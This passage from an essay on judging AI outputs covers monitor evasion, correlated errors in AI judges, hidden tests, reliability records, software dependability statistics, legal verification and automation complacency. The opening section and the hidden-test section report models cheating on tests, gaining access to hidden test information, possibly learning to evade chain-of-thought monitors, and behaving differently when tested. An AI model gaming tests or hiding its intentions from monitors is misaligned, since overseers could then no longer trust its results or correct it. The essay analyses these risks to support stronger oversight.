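METR draws a lesson about monitoring that depends on the same direct arrow. It found the detected misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, since a company that catches overt cheating would probably also catch something worse. One reason it gives is that OpenAI refrains from training the model against its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become *more* concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean result from a monitor is a passed check, and its value depends on whether training has taught the model to get past that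 monitor. METR thinks the usual tests before release can't settle this, because it takes deep access to a company's internal systems. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

### Checkers that share the generator's mistakes

A generator and a check can be dependent even if nobody trained one on the other. When one AI model checks another's work, the two may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

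Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 language models, most of them through two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. In one collection, with 71 models, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

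Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will seem to make the same error, and accurate models will do so most often. That could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, but it is unlikely to explain why models from the same company are especially alike.

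A judge's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the judge tends to make the same errors as the generator. Suppose a generator answers 70 percent of questions correctly, and a judge answers 80 percent correctly and passes any answer that matches its own. If their errors were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong answers, 580 of 1,000 answers would pass, and 560 of those, or 97 percent, would be correct. Now suppose the judge is still 80 percent accurate overall, but it is wrong on 40 percent of the questions the generator gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. Then about 692 answers would pass, and 620 of those, or 90 percent, would be correct.

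Kim and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they used models as judges. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated, so only agreement beyond that level counts:

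$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

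Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A more capable checker will therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may coincide with the generator's. The models in both studies are now old, so neither study shows how strong the effect is today.

More recent work has found the same problem in panels of judges. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the average of $n$ equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

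$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

By this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation $\rho$ would be worth fewer than five independent ones. If Hossain and colleagues had ignored the shared errors, they would have declared one system significantly better than another when the evidence didn't justify it in up to 28 percent of their comparisons.

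Using a different kind of checker doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that the two made many of the same errors. Possible causes include reading the instructions too literally and a shared tendency to avoid giving top marks, but the data couldn't distinguish between them.

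The remedy depends on the cause. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give several reasons two doctors might agree on a diagnosis. They may have used the same test results, one may have told the other what to think, or they may have had similar training. Two AI judges can likewise rely on the same faulty answer key, which a better key would fix. If one judge reads the other's verdict, the user can hide it. Similar training is harder to undo. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when training has consistently built an error into a model, all of its attempts will repeat it, so asking the model to check itself won't help.

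### Hidden and fresh checks

To judge how much assurance a pass gives, a user therefore needs to know not only the generator's success rate but also whether developers trained it on this check or similar ones, and whether the checker is likely to share its mistakes. The number of attempts matters too, as it did with retries. Mayo mentions a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing with many later traits. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, and a reader who saw only those could not tell whether chance had produced them.

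The obvious remedy is to add a check that the generator has had no chance to fit. Suppose an output from generator A passes the check A was trained on and then passes a fresh one, which has $s = 0.95$ and, even for wrong outputs that passed the first check, $f = 0.05$. The probability that the output is correct then rises from 94.5 to 99.7 percent. This is the point in favour of Penny's theory. After a good fresh check, it matters much less that A's developers trained it on the old one.

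But a fresh check may have the same gaps as the old one, particularly if the same people wrote both. Suppose half of the wrong outputs that passed the first check did so because of a gap that the second also has, and the second passes 5 percent of the rest. An output that passes both then has only a 97 percent probability of being correct.

Hidden tests can leak, too. Some of the cheating METR detected gave GPT-5.6 Sol information about tests that it wasn't supposed to see. A model that recognises when it is being tested may also behave differently in a hidden test than in use.

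A test can lose its value even if no one sees its contents. If developers build 20 equally good versions of a model and try each on the same 100 hidden problems, and each version has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem, the best score will average about 59 percent. If the developers choose the version with that score, the score partly reflects luck on those problems, so they need new ones to find out how good the version is.

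Measuring how a check performs on a particular generator's work is often more useful. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this for every pairing of model and judge, using questions with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples. For generator A, a user could have an expert closely examine 50 outputs that had passed. If A's false-pass rate is 0.5, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong, and on average about three will be. If the rate is 0.05, that chance falls to about 25 percent. The expert has to be able to recognise A's mistakes, and the result may not hold after further training.

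Users often have to take the developer's word that a test was hidden from the model. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about prediction, considers a scientist who claims to have predicted data that she already had. It quotes the philosopher Michael Gardner, who called such a lie "a form of scientific dishonesty akin to fabricating experimental results". A developer who falsely claims that a model was never exposed to the tests misleads users in the same way, even if every reported pass is real.

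## What a reliability record says about outputs not yet checked

Even a perfect check shows only whether the checked output is correct. The system's record may still be the best evidence about the next output. Philosophers have reached a similar point by asking why a source's reliability matters once it has delivered the truth.

Linda Zagzebski argues that the reliability of a belief's source adds no value to a belief that is already true. She compares this to coffee. A reliable espresso machine is worth having because it makes good espresso, but a cup that tastes good is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Olsson (2007), in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, quotes similar arguments from Ward Jones and Richard Swinburne.

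Plato observed that knowledge is worth more than a belief that merely happens to be true. Reliabilists, who say that knowledge is roughly true belief from a reliable process, seem unable to explain why if truth is the only thing that makes a belief worth having. Olsson points out that many of their opponents have the same problem. If good reasons matter only because they make a belief more likely to be true, they also add nothing to a belief that is already true.

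The redundancy argument differs from the swamping problem in being about confidence rather than value. Suppose a model answers a question correctly and nobody has checked the answer. By Zagzebski's reasoning, the answer is worth no more if the model is usually right, since it is true either way. But the person who asked doesn't know it is true, so the model's good record would give them good reason to be more confident in it.

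Brown (2012) argues in *The Utility of Knowledge* that reliability has value as a sign, so it is no use to someone who already knows what it indicates. Someone choosing between two cups of coffee prefers the one from the reliable machine, but stops caring about the machine after learning that both cups taste equally good. Similarly, shoppers prefer yellow bananas to green ones because they can't see the flesh and the colour is a sign of ripeness.

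### Why reliability matters for the next output

Olsson thinks the comparison with coffee fails in one respect. A later error can make someone doubt an earlier correct output, whereas a bad second espresso doesn't make the first one worse. For example, a driver going to Larissa uses an unreliable navigation system, which correctly indicates a right turn at the first junction. When it later directs the driver down a road that ends in a remote place, the driver has reason to doubt the first turn as well, and may give up a true belief.

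This advantage of reliable sources applies only to beliefs that nobody has confirmed in another way. If the driver had seen a road sign at the first junction, the later mistake would be no reason to doubt that turn. Olsson adds that people need to remember where their beliefs came from, or they won't know which ones to reconsider.

*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson 2009) defends another answer, which Olsson had developed with Goldman. On this view, a true belief from a reliable source is no better in itself than one from an unreliable source, but the person who holds it is better off because they are more likely to get further true beliefs in future. Suppose a traveller must take the correct road at three junctions, and a local guide has just got the first one right. The chance that the guide will get the other two right is about 90 percent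 if the guide is right 95 percent of the time, but only 36 percent if the guide is right 60 percent of the time.

The answer relies on four conditions that Olsson says normally hold: similar problems keep coming up, the method that solved one is usually still available for the next, people reuse a method unless they have reason to think it failed, and a method that has been reliable usually stays reliable. A user can expect an AI model's past success to continue only if the same conditions hold. A company can suddenly change these conditions by withdrawing or changing the model.

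Jonathan Kvanvig objects that someone who wants chocolate and has an accurate list of shops that sell it gains nothing from a second list of shops that are *likely* to sell it. Olsson replies that this example leaves out future searches. If the first list came from a reliable website, the same website will probably help next time.

Isaac Levi raised a different doubt, that people never have to choose between knowing something and merely having a true belief about it. Olsson grants that people can't make this choice for themselves, but says that an observer can see that a friend was right by luck and recommend a better method. Users of AI models are often in the observer's position, because they can compare two models that both gave the right answer and decide which to ask next.

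*The Value of Knowledge*, notes for a 2011 philosophy course at Harvard, raises the further worry that Goldman and Olsson may have shown only that a belief *together with* its source is valuable. A cup of coffee next to a Vermeer is no better as coffee, though the two together are worth a great deal. The notes also compare a reliably formed belief to a cash machine receipt that shows a balance of a million dollars. The receipt makes it more likely that the money is there, but it doesn't help produce the money, so it isn't valuable in the way the money is.

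A third objection is that people who stop using a method when they suspect it has failed are already judging its reliability for themselves, which reliabilism was not supposed to require.

These are serious objections to a theory of why knowledge is valuable, but they do little to weaken the practical case for using a track record. Someone deciding whether they can afford a house needs only an accurate receipt, even though the receipt didn't create the money. Likewise, a company deciding whether to use a model again needs only a record that indicates how well it will do.

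Brown shows that if all that matters is the expected number of true beliefs, evidence of reliability adds something only while some beliefs remain unchecked. If a person has just one belief and it is known to be true, learning that it came from a reliable process can't raise that number. It can if the person also has a second belief whose truth is still unknown. Suppose a teacher knows that two students both got the first exam question right, one by a sound method and the other perhaps by guessing. The teacher will expect the student with the sound method to do better on the second question. But once the teacher has marked every answer and found them all correct, the students' methods no longer affect the expected number of right answers.

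### What a run of clean checks shows

A user who checks 300 of a generator's outputs and finds no errors is in the same position as Tan's engineers, who had 299 clean results. If 1 percent of the outputs were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9 percent. Tan gives the rule of thumb that after $n$ checks without a failure, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 percent confidence is roughly $3/n$.

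The rule takes no account of what the user knew beforehand. Bayesian statisticians include this as a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible error rate before any checks. A user with no idea how good the generator is might start with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Another user might have evidence from the developer's tests and from similar models that the error rate is about 1 percent. Statisticians could represent this with a prior called Beta(1, 99), which has an average of 1 percent. With a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, the expected error rate after $k$ errors in $n$ checks is

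$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so the two users' expected error rates after a run of clean checks are as follows.

| Clean checks | Uniform prior | Prior from process evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.032% |

The process evidence makes a large difference after 20 checks, a small one after 300, and almost none after 3,000. It is equivalent to 98 clean checks, because that many would turn the first user's prior into Beta(1, 99). Before adopting that prior, a user should ask whether the developer's tests deserve as much weight as 98 checks on the user's own tasks.

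The answer matters most when checks start to fail. If two of the first 20 outputs are wrong, the user with the uniform prior expects an error rate of 13.6 percent, and the user with the favourable prior expects 2.5 percent. But under the favourable prior, the chance of two or more errors was only about 3 percent. It may be wiser to suspect that the developer's tests were unlike the user's tasks than to keep averaging the test results with the user's own checks.

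A low error rate can still produce many errors. After 300 checks that find no errors, the chance that the next 1,000 outputs are all correct is 23 percent with the uniform prior and 29 percent with the favourable prior.

These figures are correct only if checks catch every error and errors are independent. If checks catch only 80 percent of errors, 300 checks that find no errors show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1.25 percent, rather than 1 percent. If the 300 outputs came from 30 tasks, ten per task, and the generator tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the checks provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the upper limit is close to 10 percent.

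Finally, the checked outputs have to be representative. With a finished batch, a user can ensure this by checking a random sample, without assuming anything about how the generator works. But the user can't sample next year's outputs, so applying the result to them requires assuming that neither the generator nor the tasks will change much, and especially that the tasks won't get harder.

Some checks use up what they test. A manufacturer has to open a sealed vial of medicine to test it for bacteria, and then no patient can have it. If 1 percent of a large batch is contaminated and the manufacturer tests 20 vials, the chance of finding any contamination is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18 percent. A 95 percent chance would require testing about 300 vials. No vial that reaches a patient has been tested, so assurance about it comes only from tests on other vials and from evidence about how the factory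 works, such as whether its equipment reached the right temperature. When the sample is as small as 20 vials, most of the assurance must come from the evidence about the factory.

### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced this problem long before they used AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that equipment on passenger aircraft should cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, this still allows about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

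They consider a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer who started with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of running a billion more.

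A strong prior can shorten the test, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Suppose engineers want an even chance that a program will run for a million hours, and can test it for only 1,000. With the simplest prior of the type Littlewood and Strigini use, they would need to believe before the test that the program had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

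Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

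The waiting times depend on how quickly engineers can run tests. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years shrinks to 16 days. A company that can check an AI model's outputs automatically may also be able to run millions of tests. But looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that doubts about the tests become more important as tests become easier to run. Even a billion clean results can't rule out a fault that affects one output in 100,000 if the test is unable to detect it.

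In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that process evidence could make up for the tests that nobody has time to run. Suppose a development method has produced $n$ products, all of which met an extreme reliability target. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next product will also meet the target is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has about an 8 percent chance of falling short.

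A failure-free test adds very little to this. If a substandard product fails on average once in 100,000 hours, it would still pass a 1,000-hour test 99 percent of the time, so passing lowers the chance that the product is substandard only from 8.33 to 8.26 percent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good process and a failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

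In practice, the evidence that a development method works is weaker than a record of ten successes in ten uses. In 2011 critics complained that safety standards still prescribed stricter development practices for more critical software, with little hard evidence of how well those practices worked. Nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from facts about development, because the available prediction methods didn't produce trustworthy results.

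### Making cautious use of process evidence

Later researchers developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for engineers who have some process evidence but can't justify a complete prior. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. That evidence may be the quality of the development process, the expertise of the team or the software's performance elsewhere. Many priors are compatible with those few beliefs, so the assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

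Suppose the evidence supports a 50 percent chance that a program has no faults at all, and nothing more. Let $x$ be the chance that it fails on each use if it does have faults. After $k$ uses without failure, the probability that it will get through the next $m$ is at least

$$\min_x \; \frac{0.5 + 0.5(1-x)^{k+m}}{0.5 + 0.5(1-x)^{k}}.$$

The worst case is a program with an intermediate failure rate, because a very faulty program would already have failed during the test, and one that almost never fails would probably get through the next $m$ uses as well. If the future period is as long as the test, the probability of no failure in that period is at least 83 percent. The process evidence alone guarantees only 50 percent, and an observer who started with no opinion and has only the test would also put it at 50 percent. For a period ten times as long as the test, the minimum is 60 percent,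 compared with 9 percent for the observer who has only the test.

This is a much larger gain than Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993, and it comes from treating perfection as a real possibility. They later came to favour this approach themselves, arguing in 2011 that good development practices aim to avoid bugs altogether and are therefore evidence that a program is perfect rather than that it fails at some particular low rate.

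Suppose an assessor's evidence supports only a 90 percent chance that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, all of that 90 percent probability falls on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and the assessor could not claim a lower rate, however many tests the system passed without failure.

The result then depends on whether the assessor can justify the 50 percent. That may be possible for a short program with a simple job, but it seems hard for a large AI model, which nobody expects to be right every time. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report earlier findings that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

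People have tried to apply these methods to machine learning in self-driving cars. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. At the time, Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the same question, but concludes that how to justify a strong enough prior "remains an unsolved problem".

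*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests getting the prior from a simpler part of the car, a subsystem that only has to bring it safely to a stop. This subsystem might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods and combine that evidence with road tests. The driving software could then make mistakes without causing an accident, as long as the subsystem stopped the car. As with Lean's kernel, the process evidence is strong because it concerns something much simpler than an AI model.

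Records from other settings help less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has completed 200 driving scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old setting raises confidence in the vehicle from 84.4 to about 89.9 percent, and more scenarios from the old setting would add almost nothing.

Engineers can also build up a record while limiting the harm from any failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which the cautious calculation covers only a limited period ahead. In the example with a 50 percent chance of perfection, if a few cars drove 10,000 miles without failure, that would justify at least 83 percent confidence that the next 10,000 would also be free of failure. If those also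 went well, engineers could plan for a longer period. But this approach suits only systems whose early failures society can tolerate.

### How much to check

A check prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the check catches the mistake. If $L$ is the loss from relying on a wrong output and $C$ is the cost of checking, the check is worthwhile on average when

$$(1-p)(1-f)L > C.$$

Here $1-p$ is the error rate, which the user estimates from process evidence, and $1-f$ is the chance that the check catches an error. If the check also rejects some good outputs, the right-hand side should also include the cost of discarding or redoing them.

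Suppose a lawyer uses an AI model to draft a court filing. Looking up a citation to confirm that the case exists costs $5 of the lawyer's time and catches 95 percent of invented cases. Filing an invented case would cost $10,000. The check is therefore worthwhile if more than one citation in 1,900 is invented. By the rule of three, the lawyer would need a record of about 5,700 citations with none invented to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,900. Hardly any record could justify skipping a check this cheap and effective.

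Checking whether the draft omits an important case costs much more. Suppose repeating the research would cost the lawyer $2,000 and would catch an omitted case 60 percent of the time, and an omission that wasn't caught would cost $20,000. Repeating the research is then worthwhile only if more than about 17 percent of drafts omit an important case. A modest record might be enough to show that the rate is lower and so justify skipping the search.

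The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) takes a similar approach to lawyers' duties. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that under the Opinion, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may do less when earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Under the Opinion, process evidence can therefore replace some checking of outputs, but some review is still needed.

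Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that lawyers rarely have the evidence they would need: how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies measure only how often certain tools failed when tested, and the tools keep changing. A lawyer who has often used a model to summarize short documents may have no idea how well it drafts arguments from long ones.

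According to Williams, courts and bar associations lack such evidence, so they rely instead on training courses, checklists and signed statements that a review took place. One law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. The policy didn't specify how much checking the task needed.

Williams also stresses that reviewers can't find every error by reading the output. A lawyer can catch a false quotation by comparing it with the source, but nothing on the page points to a missing case. The only way to find one is to repeat the work that the tool was supposed to save. A measured error rate would be most useful for these omissions, since checking for them directly takes so long.

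Williams doubts that the statistical methods lawyers use for searching documents can help assess generated briefs. In those searches, the set of documents is fixed, so researchers can measure what share of the relevant ones a program found. A generated brief is a single piece of writing, and Williams says that a judgement about one brief doesn't carry over to others. That is right about one brief, but a firm that produces 1,000 similar briefs a year could choose 50 at random and have an expert repeat the research for each. This would give a fair estimate of how often the others leave something out, until the tool or the work changed. Williams relies on the same kind of inference in proposing shared benchmarks and software that firms could use to test tools on their own documents.

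The cost rule compares average losses, but the law may require more checking than the rule does. Williams reads the law as obliging lawyers to verify whatever they can verify independently, such as whether a case exists. The loss also has to include harm to the client and the court, because a lawyer who counted only the likely fine would check too little.

Reviewers often don't have time to check every output. Suppose 100 outputs arrive each day and a reviewer can check 20. One generator produces 80 of the outputs and is wrong 1 percent of the time, and another produces the remaining 20 and is wrong 20 percent of the time. The 100 outputs contain about five errors on average. A random 20 will contain about one of them, while the 20 from the worse generator will contain about four. The records add a lot here, even though every check may be decisive, because the reviewer can use them to choose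 which outputs to check.

Stopping all checks on the better generator would still be a mistake. Suppose an update raises its error rate from 1 to 10 percent while the reviewer is checking one output in 20 at random and catching 95 percent of the errors in that sample. The reviewer would first catch an error after about 210 outputs on average, and by then about 20 wrong ones would have gone out. With no spot checks, the reviewer would learn of the change only when somebody complained. Each check is therefore worth a little more than the cost rule implies, because it also provides evidence about later outputs.

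### When a good record makes reviewers careless

The calculations so far assume that the chance of catching an error depends only on the check, but with human reviewers it can also depend on how much they trust the generator. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor an automatic system too loosely because it seems to be working well. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Tan summarizes, found that complacency and excessive trust in automated advice affect experts as well as beginners. People overlook problems that the system fails to report and follow wrong advice, and training alone doesn't prevent these mistakes. Tan also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

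These findings don't show how much attention a reviewer loses for each improvement in a generator's record, but the loss could cancel the improvement. Suppose a generator is wrong 10 percent of the time and a careful reviewer catches 90 percent of its errors, so one output in 100 is wrong and gets through. A better version is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only 40 percent of its errors. Now 1.2 outputs in 100 are wrong and get through, so the better generator has led to slightly worse results.

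A manager who looked only at the reviewer's reported errors would see them fall from 9 in 100 outputs to 0.8 in 100, and might take this as proof of how good the new version was. To test the reviewer's checking, the manager could slip in outputs with known errors. If the reviewer caught only 8 of 20, poor checking would partly explain the low number of reported errors. The manager could also hide the generator's record from the reviewer and use it only to decide which outputs to send for review.

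## Scientific results: does it matter how an AI reached a finding?

Scientists can usually test a hypothesis without asking how anyone came up with it. A biologist might get an idea from years of reading or from a dream, and the experiment to test it would be the same. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach, who also introduced the idea of screening off, distinguished the *context of discovery*, which covers how people arrive at an idea, from the *context of justification*, which covers their reasons for accepting it.

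Philosophers disagree about where the work of neural networks belongs in science. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values, sometimes billions, set during training. Anyone with access can read these values, but people generally can't work out from them what rule the network follows. Philosophers call such a system *opaque*. It isn't obvious what would justify a scientist in believing a result produced by an opaque system.

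### A hint about knots

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that opacity does no harm when a network only helps people find a hypothesis that they then justify by other means. Its main example comes from mathematics.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe it with *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however you bend or stretch the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic. Mathematicians had thought the two kinds might be connected, but nobody had shown it. In work published in 2021, researchers trained a network to predict one algebraic invariant, the *signature*, from a knot's geometric invariants. On knots held back from training, the network was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. This accuracy convinced the researchers that a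 connection existed.

They then measured how much each geometric invariant affected the network's errors. Three of them mattered most, and the mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the *natural slope*. They guessed how the slope might be related to the signature, constructed knots that broke the rule, and corrected it until they had a theorem:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c \,\text{vol}(K)\, \text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

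Here $\sigma(K)$ is the signature of the knot $K$, $\text{vol}(K)$ and $\text{inj}(K)$ are two more geometric quantities, and $c$ is the same constant for every knot of the type the mathematicians studied. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature, and they proved it in the ordinary way.

The network was wrong about more than one knot in five, but the theorem is no less certain, because its proof doesn't rely on the network. The network's accuracy mattered earlier, when the mathematicians were deciding whether to spend time looking for a connection that might not exist. Duede thinks a good test result is enough for that decision.

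Duede argues that measuring the effect of each invariant concerned only the network's inputs, which the mathematicians already understood. This is a reply to the objection that the measurement was a way of looking inside the network, so its opacity did matter. The mathematicians could have found the same three invariants by trying different combinations of inputs. In any case, the proof doesn't depend on how they found them.

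His other example is predicting where the aftershocks of a large earthquake will occur, which geophysicists find hard. Researchers divided the Earth into small blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, one at a time, and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. According to Duede, the improved theory doesn't need the network's support, because it agrees with basic physics, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory.

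The argument is weaker here than for knots, because no proof can settle whether the new theory is right. When researchers try many quantities and keep the ones that fit best, some of the fit may be luck. So how they found the three quantities still matters, at least until the theory correctly predicts aftershocks that were not used in the search.

Duede thinks opacity can be a problem when scientists treat a network's output as the finding itself, because their reasons for believing it would then have to include how the network arrived at it. He gives protein structure prediction as an example. High accuracy on test cases supports such an output, but he thinks this support usually falls short of what a science requires.

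He explains why in another paper, *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022). Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test cases but behave very differently in use. In many fields, extreme cases are also fairly common and very varied, so even a large test will miss many of them. If scientists could read a network's rule, they could judge whether it would hold up in new conditions. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting a network, but he argues that the justification must differ from their reasons for trusting a thermometer, whose workings they understand, or a human expert.

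### Reasons to trust a system nobody can follow

Computational reliabilism, which extends Goldman's theory to machines, offers a way to justify such outputs. Durán and Formanek developed it in *Grounds for trust* (2018) for computer simulations, which take far more steps than a person could check. In their version, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman required only that the process be reliable, but Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to have reasons for thinking that it is, so Norman the clairvoyant would not meet their standard.

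Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can see whether differently built models agree, as one group did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented every person separately. They can look at which methods have worked or failed. Finally, they can rely on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own. Each source must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends.

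Durán later adapted the theory to machine learning and sorted the *reliability indicators* into three groups. The first covers technical performance, such as accuracy and the handling of errors. The second covers how well the system incorporates established scientific knowledge, including its builders' expertise. The third covers how the scientific community receives the system and its results, through debate, experiments and attempts at replication.

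Durán illustrates why performance isn't enough with a network that computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016. They used about 1,850 ID photos to train it to distinguish people with no convictions from people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. It scored 0.954 on the scale used for the aftershock forecasts. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had evidently found some real difference between the original two sets of photos. But Durán argues that the network's output couldn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with what researchers know about either.

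He contrasts this with BenevolentAI, a system that combines medical papers with data on genes, diseases and drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, its users identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other researchers warned that the drug could reduce the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with weak immune systems. BenevolentAI's users largely accepted the warning, but later laboratory tests supported their original suggestion.

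Durán counts this debate as an indicator of the system's reliability, but much of it was an output check. The critics and the laboratories were examining the drug, and what they learned would have been just as relevant if a doctor had suggested it. Durán comes close to saying this. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that finds patterns in data without using medical knowledge. He says researchers shouldn't accept its suggestion of a drug at face value, but could be justified in accepting it after clinical trials had shown that the drug worked.

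The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a very serious error can make a system unreliable even if it is so rare that the success rate hardly changes. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses an Ariane 5 rocket that failed about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4, but on the new rocket the horizontal velocity value was too large for the space the program had set aside for it. Durán argues that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. In this case, nobody had properly verified that the old software suited the new rocket. That seems right about Ariane 5, but a missing indicator is much easier to see after a failure than before one.

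### Who has to understand the failures?

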